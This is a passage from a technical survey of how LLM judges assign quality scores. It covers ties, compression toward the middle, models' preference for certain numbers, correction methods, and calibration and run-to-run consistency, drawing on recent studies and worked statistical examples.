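| Text B | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.5 |

Both texts get a 4, even though the model gives A four times B's chance of a 5 and B more than twice A's chance of a 3 or lower. The program keeps only the most likely score for each text, which discards the half-point difference in their expected scores. Sampling each score from its distribution would recover some of that difference, but unreliably, since A would score higher 48% of the time, B would score higher 14% of the time, and they would tie 38% of the time. Reporting the mean would separate the two texts every time. How well that works with real judges is covered in a later section.

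In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale of 0 to 100. Two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time, and the top-scoring answer shared its score with at least one other in 99% of cases. Ties this frequent are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the scores to pick the best of four answers.

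The small number of values can't fully explain the ties. If GPT-5 had used 20 values equally often and independently of the prompt, only 5% of pairs would have tied. Most of its scores for a single prompt must have fallen on one or two values, partly because answers to the same prompt resemble each other and partly because models favour certain numbers (see the next section).

The same study then showed GPT-5 both answers at once for 7,000 pairs and asked which was better, with a tie allowed. It concludes that much of the tying comes from the coarse output rather than from an inability to tell answers apart. That conclusion fits the example of texts A and B, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because a model that sees two answers side by side has information it lacks when it scores each one alone.

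In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 candidate answers in several formats to measure how much a longer scale helps. The 0–100 scale was only as fine as a scale with 7 to 12 levels used equally often. This made it two or three times as fine as the 1–5 scale, although it has about twenty times as many levels. With a yes-or-no verdict, the top score was tied in 77 to 78% of prompts, so most selections depended on chance.

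They also found that a popular statistic, Kendall's tau-b, conceals the problem. The yes-or-no verdict was the best format by tau-b but the worst at picking the best answer. It was also the worst by tau-a, which divides agreements minus disagreements by the total number of pairs, including those the judge leaves tied. Tau-b discounts tied pairs, even though someone who has to choose one answer must still decide between them.

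Ties don't harm every use of a judge. Gondara and colleagues used the scores to select training data and fine-tuned 66 models on it. Selecting with a judge worked better than selecting at random, but they could not detect a difference between the formats.

### A pull to the middle

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) studied drawings rather than texts. In the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock face showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues chose 597 drawings with human scores from a large American study of ageing: 100 for each score except 0, which had only 97. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet each scored all the drawings at temperature zero, using a written description of the six levels.

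The models avoided the ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0. Of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, it gave a 4 to 60 and a 5 to only 22. Gemini gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100. The usual summary statistic, the share of scores within one level of the human score, doesn't reflect this. It was 92% for GPT-5, about the same as for the best vision model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the task.

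GPT-5's scores only partly support their argument that it can distinguish the levels and merely avoids the extreme scores. As evidence, they cite the 26 drawings with a human score of 4 that it gave a 5. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings rated 5, which suggests that it was not distinguishing between those two levels at all and that stretching its scores would not help. The argument works better at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings rated 0 and to only 2 of the 100 rated 1, so it did detect a difference, but its threshold for giving a 0 was too strict.

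Showing GPT-5 thirty scored drawings first, five for each level, raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings rated 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those rated 0. Removing the medical language from the prompt did not weaken the models' tendency to give middle scores, which is evidence against the idea that they were being cautious about a diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues suspect that alignment training taught the models to avoid extreme ratings, as people do, but they did not test this.

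Errors in the human scores could produce some of the same pattern. If a rater wrongly gives a drawing 5, the top score, the correct score must be lower, so even a perfect judge would average below 5 on the drawings rated 5. Zhang and colleagues have no second human rating to estimate this effect, so they can account for it only by comparing GPT-5 with the trained vision model, which was subject to the same human errors. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the vision model's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096), and it made errors towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings, against 25.6% for the vision model. Label errors therefore don't explain all of GPT-5's compression, but the unexplained part is small by this measure.

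*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had better human data. One of its test sets contains 258 essays by secondary-school students learning English. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, giving 1,548 essay-trait pairs. The judges included three inexpensive LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two versions of Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

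The slopes of the judges' scores against the human scores ranged from 0.29 for one version of Jev to 0.44 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the human raters placed an essay one level higher, every judge's score rose by less than half a level on average.

These judges scored lower than the human raters, Gemini by 0.54 levels on average and the others by about one level. The raters gave a 4 or a 5 in 25.4% of their ratings, while no judge did so for more than 4.2% of the pairs. Adding one level to each of Gemini's scores doubled its exact agreement with the human label, from 29.8% to 59.6%. Such a shift corrects the average but doesn't change the slope, except where a score hits the end of the scale.

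Fitting one human rater's scores to the other's also gives a slope below 1, at 0.50, because the two often disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that comparing the judges with this figure understates their compression, since the judges' target was the average of two ratings, which contains less error than a single rating. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, a slope of 0.50 means that true quality and error each account for half of a single rating's variance. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance, so true quality accounts for 1 / 1.5, or 67%, of the variance of the average. A judge that knew the true quality of every essay would therefore have a slope of about 0.67. The judges' slopes of 0.29 to 0.44 are clearly lower, but the shortfall is much smaller than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

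Human error can mislead even more when researchers look only at the texts that humans scored highest or lowest. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On the fifth of essays with the lowest human scores, the models averaged 62 points above the human score, and on the fifth with the highest, they averaged 216 points below it. Human error explains some of this apparently severe compression, because essays with very high scores include many that a rater overrated, and any independent judge will score those lower.

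Sunkavalli therefore ran a check on four sets of English essays that two raters had scored independently. The check used the first rater's scores only to sort the essays into groups and the second rater's scores as the comparison, so errors that affected the sorting could not affect the comparison. All 11 judges in this check still showed compression on two of the sets. They showed none on the third, and on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, they exaggerated the differences between essays. So compression by LLM judges is real on some tasks, but it is not a fixed property of the models.

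### How much a good predictor compresses

As the previous section explained, the law of total variance implies that even the best possible predictor under squared error gives scores that vary less than human ratings. How much less depends on the correlation between its scores and the ratings. A narrow spread in a model's printed scores therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the wrong loss.

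Let ŷ be the ideal prediction, the average human rating of all texts that look the same to the model. The prediction error, *y* − ŷ, averages zero for every text *x*, so it is uncorrelated with ŷ. The covariance of prediction and rating is therefore

Cov(ŷ, *y*) = Cov(ŷ, ŷ + error) = Var(ŷ).

Write σ for a standard deviation and *r* for the correlation between predictions and ratings. Then

*r* = Cov(ŷ, *y*) / (σ(ŷ) σ(*y*)) = σ(ŷ) / σ(*y*),

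which means that the spread of the predictions is *r* times the spread of the human ratings. The slope of the predictions against the ratings is

Cov(ŷ, *y*) / Var(*y*) = Var(ŷ) / Var(*y*) = *r*².

With a correlation of 0.6, the ideal predictor's scores have 60% of the human spread, and their slope against the human ratings is only 0.36. If the human ratings average 60 with a standard deviation of 20 and the relation is a straight line, texts that people rate 100 get an average prediction of 60 + 0.36 × 40 = 74.4, and texts that people rate 20 get 45.6. A chart of these numbers would show the same pull to the middle as the clock drawings, although no other predictor with the same information has a lower squared error. The predictions stay closer to the average because the available information doesn't fully separate the texts that people rate 100 from those they rate lower.

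A low slope is therefore evidence of a wrong objective only if it is lower than the judge's correlation warrants. We can check this by regressing human ratings on the judge's scores instead. For the ideal predictor, the slope of this reversed regression is Cov(ŷ, *y*) / Var(ŷ) = 1, and the texts it scores at 70 have an average human rating of 70. For any judge, the slope is *r* times the standard deviation of the human ratings divided by that of the judge's scores. The next table compares three judges that all have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings and the correct average score, and differ only in the spread of their scores. The human ratings have a standard deviation of 20.

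| Spread of judge's scores | Slope, judge on human | Slope, human on judge | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 17.1 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 17.9 |

Only the judge with a spread of 6 compresses its scores too much. Its slope is 2, so a one-point difference between its scores corresponds to a two-point difference in human rating, and doubling each score's distance from the mean would reduce its errors. The judge with a spread of 20 matches the human spread exactly but makes the largest errors of the three. Remapping scores to match the human distribution, as *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) does, therefore removes visible compression but can make the scores less accurate.

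Random errors in the human ratings don't change the slope of the reversed regression, but they lower the slope when the judge's scores are regressed on the ratings. With the reversed regression, a researcher who has only one rating per text can therefore still test for excess compression. A slope below 1 means that a one-point difference between the judge's scores corresponds, on average, to less than one point of human rating, so the scores are spread too widely for how well they predict the ratings. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits the same line, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 as the ideal, but mistakenly describes a slope well below 1 as compression to the middle.

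For the invented judge with scores from 80 to 95, the slope of human ratings on judge scores is 750 / 170, or 4.4, so nearly all of its compression is excess. In the essay results, one version of Jev had a slope of 0.37 for its scores on human ratings, and its rank correlation with the raters' mean, averaged over the six traits, was 0.481. The slopes in the two directions always multiply to *r*², so the slope of human ratings on Jev's scores is roughly 0.23 / 0.37, or 0.6. This estimate is rough because it uses a rank correlation in place of Pearson's and combines a pooled slope with an average over traits. But it suggests that Jev's scores, despite their low slope, were spread too widely for how well they predicted the ratings, so the remedy would be better predictions rather than a wider spread. Jev is a classifier and not an LLM judge, so Gemini's slope of 0.44 could have a different explanation.

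Sunkavalli's check with a second rater does not settle this either. It removes the effect of human error, but the judge's scores would still be compressed if it was uncertain about the essays and kept its scores near the middle as a result.

Hedging under squared error cannot explain the other two patterns. The ideal predictor's scores have the same average as the human ratings, so they would not crowd near the top unless the human ratings did too. But a model trained on overly generous ratings would crowd its scores there under either loss. Minimizing squared error also doesn't require different texts to get exactly the same score. Ties suggest that the cause is how the program turns the distribution into a score, which can also cause excess compression. If 4 is the most likely rating for nearly every text in a collection, a program that picks the most likely rating will print 4 almost every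 time, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

### A judge that exaggerated the difference

Sometimes a judge's scores are too far apart. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied the output of a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into hard-to-read source code. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote this code with descriptive names and comments. A smaller Claude model then rated the usefulness of both versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which, and a human volunteer did the same for 20 pairs.

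| Rater | Decompiler output | Rewritten code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| LLM judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge's gap was 2.8 times as large as the human volunteer's, although the two ranked the code similarly (Spearman correlation 0.77). They disagreed mostly about the decompiler output, which the volunteer rated moderately useful and the judge rated nearly useless.

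This evidence is weak because it comes from one volunteer with no experience of reverse engineering. When the volunteer rated four of the pairs again, only a quarter of the ratings matched the first ones. Asjad had not registered the comparison in advance and does not treat the human ratings as correct. Still, the direction was consistent. The judge reported a larger gap than the volunteer did in 17 of the 20 pairs and on all four rated qualities. The judge's scores for the decompiled functions also averaged 1.30 on a scale that starts at 1, so they could vary only a little. A judge can therefore overstate the difference between two groups of texts while giving nearly the same score to everything within each group.

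## Why models prefer certain numbers

A judge's probability for a score depends partly on the text and partly on how common that score is for the judge in general. Bayes' rule separates the two. With the instructions held fixed,

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of score *y* averaged over all texts, and *p*(*x* | *y*) measures how typical text *x* is of those that get a *y*. Suppose a judge starts with a probability of 0.5 on 8 and 0.1 on 6, and a translation is three times as typical of the sixes as of the eights. The products are 0.5 × 1 and 0.1 × 3, so the judge still prints an 8.

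A high starting probability for a score can be correct. If human raters give half of all translations an 8, a good judge should start with a 50% probability of an 8. Number preference causes errors when the judge's starting probabilities differ from how often raters give each score.

### Round numbers, school grades and token counts

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 100. Among 64,000 scores, 90 and 95 were far more common than neighbours such as 92. Scores also peaked at the other multiples of 5 from 60 up, and the models hardly used the range from 1 to 60. Both models date from 2023, so the results may not apply to current ones.

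They also tried several scales with GPT-4 and calculated the Kendall correlation with expert ratings, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They took single answers at temperature 0 and averages of ten answers at temperature 1.

| Scale | One answer | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–5, plus the word "strong" or "weak" | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1–5 in steps of a third | 0.413 | 0.392 |
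| 1–10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

The 1–10 scale did best on average, but no scale was best for every quality measured. A single answer from 1 to 100 gave the highest correlation of all the methods for coherence (0.463) and the lowest for fluency (0.308).

Later models also round. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) asked models to grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. Most of the grades were multiples of 5, and 65 was consistently the most common. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found the same rounding in investment advice. Without web search, 89–100% of the percentages that models recommended were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family, so rounding depends partly on what else is in the prompt. The preferred number also varies, from 65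 in *CBEVAL* to 90 or 95 elsewhere.

Explanations for the rounding are mostly conjecture. People also round their ratings, and Stureborg and colleagues suppose that models picked this up from human text, though they say how this happened is an open question. They also point out that school grades often leave 1 to 60 largely unused. Both ideas are plausible, but testing them would require comparing a judge's scores with the ratings and grades in its pre-training data.

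Researchers have partly tested a simpler idea, that models output the number tokens they saw most often in training. *Benford's Curse* (2025) counted digits in a 22.4-terabyte pre-training collection and found that small digits are much more common than large ones. Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families showed a similar bias towards small digits. But a judge that followed these frequencies would give too many ones and twos, whereas the judges above favoured high scores. Overall digit counts therefore can't explain the generous scores, although the frequency of numbers that follow evaluations might.

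A model may also favour a number such as 90 when giving a rating but avoid it when choosing numbers freely. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini favoured 47 and 57 when asked for random numbers, much as people favour numbers containing a 7. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models avoid round numbers when they choose freely, while base models, which have had only pre-training, do not. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini picked multiples of 10 in only 37% of comparisons with other numbers.

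Scores already in the context also influence the next score a model gives. When GPT-4 rated a summary's coherence and then its consistency in one reply, Stureborg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.979 between the two scores, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings.

### Before and after alignment training

*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether alignment training makes models prefer certain numbers. The study compared four base models with their aligned versions: Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The models rated translations in seven language pairs and grammar corrections in three datasets, among other tasks, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers sampled ten answers for each text at temperature 0.7, discarded any that were not numbers, moved out-of-range numbers to the nearest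 end of the scale, and averaged the results.

Their measure of number preference is the kurtosis of these averages across texts,

kurtosis = E[(*s* − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3,

where *s* is a score, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. The value is large when nearly all scores sit on one number and a few lie far away. If 99% of texts get an 8 and 1% get a 0, it is 95.

The rise was largest for English–German translation, where the human ratings had a kurtosis of 1.48.

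| Model | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, aligned | Correlation with humans, base | Correlation with humans, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

(For the aligned Qwen2, one table in the paper repeats Llama's 21.05, apparently by mistake, while two others give 4.21.)

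Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar correction, but in only 15 of the 28 on translation. In translation, it rose for Gemma in every language pair and for Qwen2 only in English–German. Sato and colleagues suggest that languages such as Nepali and Sinhala show less of the effect because alignment data contains little text in them.

Kurtosis is also a doubtful measure of number preference. A judge that gives half of its texts a 0 and the other half a 9 uses only two numbers, yet the kurtosis of its scores is −2, the lowest possible. Averaging ten answers per text can also hide a preference. If a base model's answers hardly depend on the text, the kurtosis of their average is only a tenth of that of single answers, so the model could have a favourite number and still come out near 0. Averaging does not reduce the kurtosis for an aligned model that gives the same answer ten times. Part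 of the measured rise may therefore reflect steadier answers rather than a stronger preference.

The histograms are better evidence. In most language pairs, the aligned models' scores clustered around 8 with similar distributions, even though the human ratings had quite different distributions. The base models' scores varied more, but Sato and colleagues concede that this may be because base models follow instructions poorly and answer more or less at random. Alignment training still improved the models' judgments overall, raising the correlation with human ratings in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons.

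They then tried three remedies on the aligned models:

- **Raising the temperature** reduced kurtosis but didn't necessarily improve accuracy. The best correlations came at 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three.
- **Reweighting the answers** gave each of the ten a weight of *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*), where *p* is how often the model prints a score and *q* is how often humans give it. For English–German, this cut Mistral's kurtosis from 52.9 to 3.4, but its correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Llama's correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.38.
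- **Changing the score range** worked best. On English grammar corrections, a 1–5 scale in place of 0–9 raised Mistral's correlation from 0.25 to 0.33 and Llama's from 0.18 to 0.25, but lowered Qwen2's from 0.37 to 0.35. For Gemma on English–German, 1–100 was better than 0–9, with a correlation of 0.14 against 0.08.

No general rule says which range will suit a given model and task, and Sato and colleagues call this remedy heuristic.

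If alignment training adds most of the preference, next-token pre-training on web text is not the main cause. Cross-entropy loss could still contribute, because instruction tuning usually minimises the same loss on example replies instead of web pages. If those replies rate most things 8 out of 10, a model that learns them perfectly will do so too. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning use other objectives, which can concentrate probability on a single answer. The developers of the four models have not disclosed all of their alignment data and methods, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these stages.

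West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, come closer to separating them, though with random numbers rather than ratings. They asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four aligned versions for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. Even the base model chose 7 most often, but its answers were spread fairly evenly. The aligned versions were at least roughly ten times further from uniform on a chi-squared measure. Of the four, the version with only supervised instruction tuning deviated least, while Meta's aligned version, which also went through preference tuning, answered 7 most of the time.

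This suggests that a mild preference exists after pre-training, that training on example replies strengthens it, and that preference tuning can strengthen it further. Training on example replies requires different text but no change to the loss. Confirming the same pattern for quality scores would require testing an openly documented model as a judge after each training stage.

### Subtracting the preference

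*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, by Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, presents a four-step method that uses random numbers to correct a judge's scoring bias. The idea is that a model asked for a random number has no text to rate, so any unevenness in its answers must come from a preference for certain numbers.

1. Write 100 versions of the request "Please generate a random integer between" the lowest and highest score, and keep the ten that the model finds most predictable as text.
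2. For each version, read off the model's probability for every score, rescale these to add up to 1, and average over the ten versions. Call the result *P*random(*y*).
3. Compute the correction *B*(*y*) = log *U*(*y*) − log *P*random(*y*), where *U* gives every score the same probability. It is negative for scores the model favours and positive for those it avoids.
4. When the model rates a text, add λ*B*(*y*) to the logit of each score. Logits are the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. The strength λ, between 0.1 and 1, is the value that works best on a set of texts with human ratings.

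Adding to a logit multiplies the probability, so before rescaling the corrected probability is

*P*(*y*) × (*U*(*y*) / *P*random(*y*))^λ.

On a scale from 1 to 5, *U* is 0.2 for every score. Suppose the model, asked for a random number, gives 5 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.2 and 3 a probability of 0.1. When it scores a particular text, it gives 5, 4 and 3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With λ = 1, the correction multiplies the text's probabilities by 0.4, 1 and 2. After rescaling, they are 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44, and the expected score falls from 4.3 to about 3.8.

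A second version of the method puts the judge's task instructions before the request for a random number. Asato and colleagues compared both versions with an older correction that measures the preference by replacing the text with "N/A". The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers with task instructions | "N/A" as text |
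|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

The version with task instructions also roughly halved the average squared error on the first three tasks. However, much of the improvement came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation on sentence similarity rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average correlation of the other four models on that task rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

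The method fails on helpfulness. Human raters gave the top score, 4, more often than any other, but four of the five models gave most answers a 3. The models seldom chose 3 when asked for random numbers on the same scale, so the correction treated it as underused and made it still more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' limited ability, but their figures also suggest a flaw in the premise. The number a model favours as a rating may differ from the one it favours as a random choice. For example, models often give 90 as a score but seldom as a random number. Adding the task instructions changed the measured preference considerably, which is further evidence that the preference depends on the request and not only on the number.

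The uniform target is questionable too. A judge with no number preference should start from the frequencies of human ratings, which are rarely uniform. The reweighting by Sato and colleagues targets those frequencies, but estimating them requires human ratings.

### Following the rubric or the digit

A rubric attaches a description to each score, for example 5 for "excellent". If the descriptions alone decided the judgment, the choice of symbols would not matter. Researchers have tested this by changing the symbols, the order, the range and the direction.

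Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the digits 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. This changed between 16% and 23% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset and the symbols, though some of those scores might also have changed if the original prompt had been run again. With ordinary digits, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 and GPT-4o leaned towards 4. Such tendencies mostly persisted after the relabelling, except in the smallest judge, Qwen3-8B. A preference for the token "4" should have disappeared when the prompt contained no 4, so the larger models' preference seems to be mainly for a level, such as second best, rather than for a particular token.

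The score a model picks can also depend on where that score's description appears in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, listed the five levels in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored position would pick each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. With the usual list from 1 to 5, an apparent preference for 5 could therefore be a preference for the last position. Averaging over several orders improved agreement with human ratings mainly for the judges with a strong position preference.

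Shifting the range of a scale gives clearer evidence that models prefer particular digits rather than positions on the scale. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had models rate the coherence of summaries on five levels numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. The smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, favoured 2 both on the 0–4 scale, where it is the middle level, and on the 2–6 scale, where it is the lowest.

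Fujinuma corrects for this with contrastive decoding, which uses a smaller model from the same family as an estimate of the shared preference. For each score, the method computes

log *p*(main model) − λ log *p*(small model)

and picks the highest result. This has the same form as the random-number correction, with the small model's probabilities in place of *P*random. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of coherence, using a 1-billion-parameter model to correct Llama and a 3-billion-parameter model to correct Qwen.

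| Range | Llama 3.1 8B | Corrected | Qwen2.5 14B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

Renumbering the same five levels reduced Qwen's correlation with human ratings by up to a third. Subtracting a smaller model's log-probabilities recovered most of the loss on the 2–6 scale but barely helped on the ordinary 1–5 scale. The method works only if the smaller model is a bad judge of quality. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen's scores were essentially unrelated to the human ratings, so subtracting its log-probabilities mostly removed the preference for certain numbers. When Fujinuma used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen instead, the correlation on the 1–5 scale dropped to 0.282, because that model can partly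 recognise quality and the subtraction removed that information too.

Another test reverses the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave seven judges the usual rubric and one in which 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor. They converted each reversed score *s* to 6 − *s* and counted how often it matched the ordinary score. They also ran the ordinary rubric twice as a baseline, because judges don't always repeat their own scores even at temperature zero. On summaries, GPT-4o-mini's scores matched in 90.1% of repeats but only 65.2% of reversals. Gemma 4 31B's match rate fell from 97.7% to 80.8%, and GPT-5.4's only from 86.2% to 81.9%.

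Across seven judges and five test sets, reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than two percentage points in 30. The judges still mostly followed the rubric. A judge that ignored the descriptions and gave the same digit both times would match itself only on texts it scored 3, because 3 means the same on both scales. For most judges, agreement fell least when they rated a summary's consistency with its source, which they could check against the article, and fell more when they rated coherence and relevance.

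Judges may sometimes confuse the direction of the reversed scale, because a scale on which 1 is best is unusual, so the test doesn't show that a favourite digit causes the mismatches. Run-to-run noise is not the main reason, at least for GPT-4o-mini. On a subset of the summaries, two runs with the reversed rubric matched each other 86.6% of the time, but ordinary and reversed runs matched only 65.0% of the time.

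Kim and colleagues also averaged the scores from both directions, which improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. Much of that gain comes from averaging two runs of any kind. The mixed average did not clearly beat both the average of two ordinary runs and the average of two reversed runs in any of 20 settings. For instance, Gemma 4's accuracy on one set of paired answers was 2.8 percentage points higher with the mixed average than with two ordinary runs, but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed runs.

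## Calibration and consistency across runs, prompts and judges

If a judge gives a summary a 4 under the usual rubric and a 3 under a reversed one, at most one of the two scores can be right. Which one depends on what a 4 should mean. The score stands in for a human rating, so texts that score 4 should have an average human rating of 4. A judge is calibrated if this holds at every score it gives. With *y* for the human rating and *s* for the judge's score, the condition is

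E[*y* | *s*] = *s* for every *s*.

A judge can get the overall average right and still be wrong on nearly every text, for example by scoring bad texts 10 points too high and good ones 10 points too low.

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination and with repeatability (giving the same text the same score again). The table shows three invented judges rating four translations that humans rated 20, 40, 60 and 80.

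| Judge | Scores | Calibrated | Discriminates | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50, 50, 50 on every run | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 70, 75, 80, 85 on every run | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | For each text, either the human rating or 50, by coin toss | Yes | Partly | No |

Judge A gives every translation the same score, which happens to equal the average rating, so it is calibrated but useless for choosing between translations. Judge B ranks the translations perfectly but scores the worst one 50 points too high. Judge C is calibrated because the translations it scores at 50 have an average rating of 50 and its other scores match the ratings. However, a second run gives each translation a different score half of the time.

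Calibration also depends on the texts being scored. On a collection with an average rating of 70, judge A's scores would be 20 points too low on average, even though the judge is the same.

A judge's confidence is calibrated if its probabilities match how often human raters give each score. For example, among all texts for which the judge gives a certain score a probability of 0.6, raters should have given that score 60% of the time. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. A judge with calibrated confidence can still print uncalibrated scores. Suppose that for some group of texts it gives a score of 5 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 1 a probability of 0.4, and raters split in the same way. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it prints a 5 for texts with an average rating of 3.4.

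### Repeating the same request

At temperatures above zero, the scatter between runs reflects how widely the model spreads its probability across scores. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the scatter but doesn't reduce the underlying uncertainty. At that setting, a model that gives 4 a probability of 0.51 and 3 a probability of 0.49 will print a 4 nearly every time.

Across ten runs per answer, Girrbach and colleagues measured how often a judge's score matched its most common score for that answer. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B were the most consistent, matching it 70–80% of the time, while Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B matched it only 40–50% of the time. Those lower rates overstate consistency, because the most common score is taken from the same ten runs and so always matches some of them. A judge that picked scores at random would match about 38% of the time on a five-level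 scale and 27% on a ten-level one.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this kind of chance agreement. It is

α = 1 − *D*(observed) / *D*(expected),

where the observed disagreement is between scores for the same text and the expected disagreement is between scores drawn from the whole collection. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Stureborg and colleagues found an alpha of 0.587 between repeated GPT-4 ratings of the same summaries, and 0.659 between different human experts. The 2023 version of GPT-4 therefore agreed with itself less well than the experts agreed with one another.

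Alpha also falls when a judge compresses its scores. If repeated scores for one text have a variance of 0.2 and all scores together have a variance of 1, alpha is about 0.8. If the overall variance is only 0.4, alpha drops to 0.5, even though repeated scores vary just as much as before. So part of the reason for GPT-4's low alpha may be a narrow range of scores rather than unusually large differences between runs.

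Newer judges give much more consistent scores across runs, at least on easier tasks. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored the answers of three Claude models five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the 9,045 answers got the same score in all five runs, which is a stricter test than matching the most common score. This task is easier than rating an essay because checking a list of facts leaves less room for doubt.

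The best consistency figures for the frontier models of 2026 are for verdicts on which of two answers is better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calculated alpha across repeated runs and counted how often the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, using two collections of paired answers, MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Judge | Alpha, MT-Bench | Changed by swap | Alpha, JudgeBench | Changed by swap |
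|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 13.7% | 0.868 | 19.6% |

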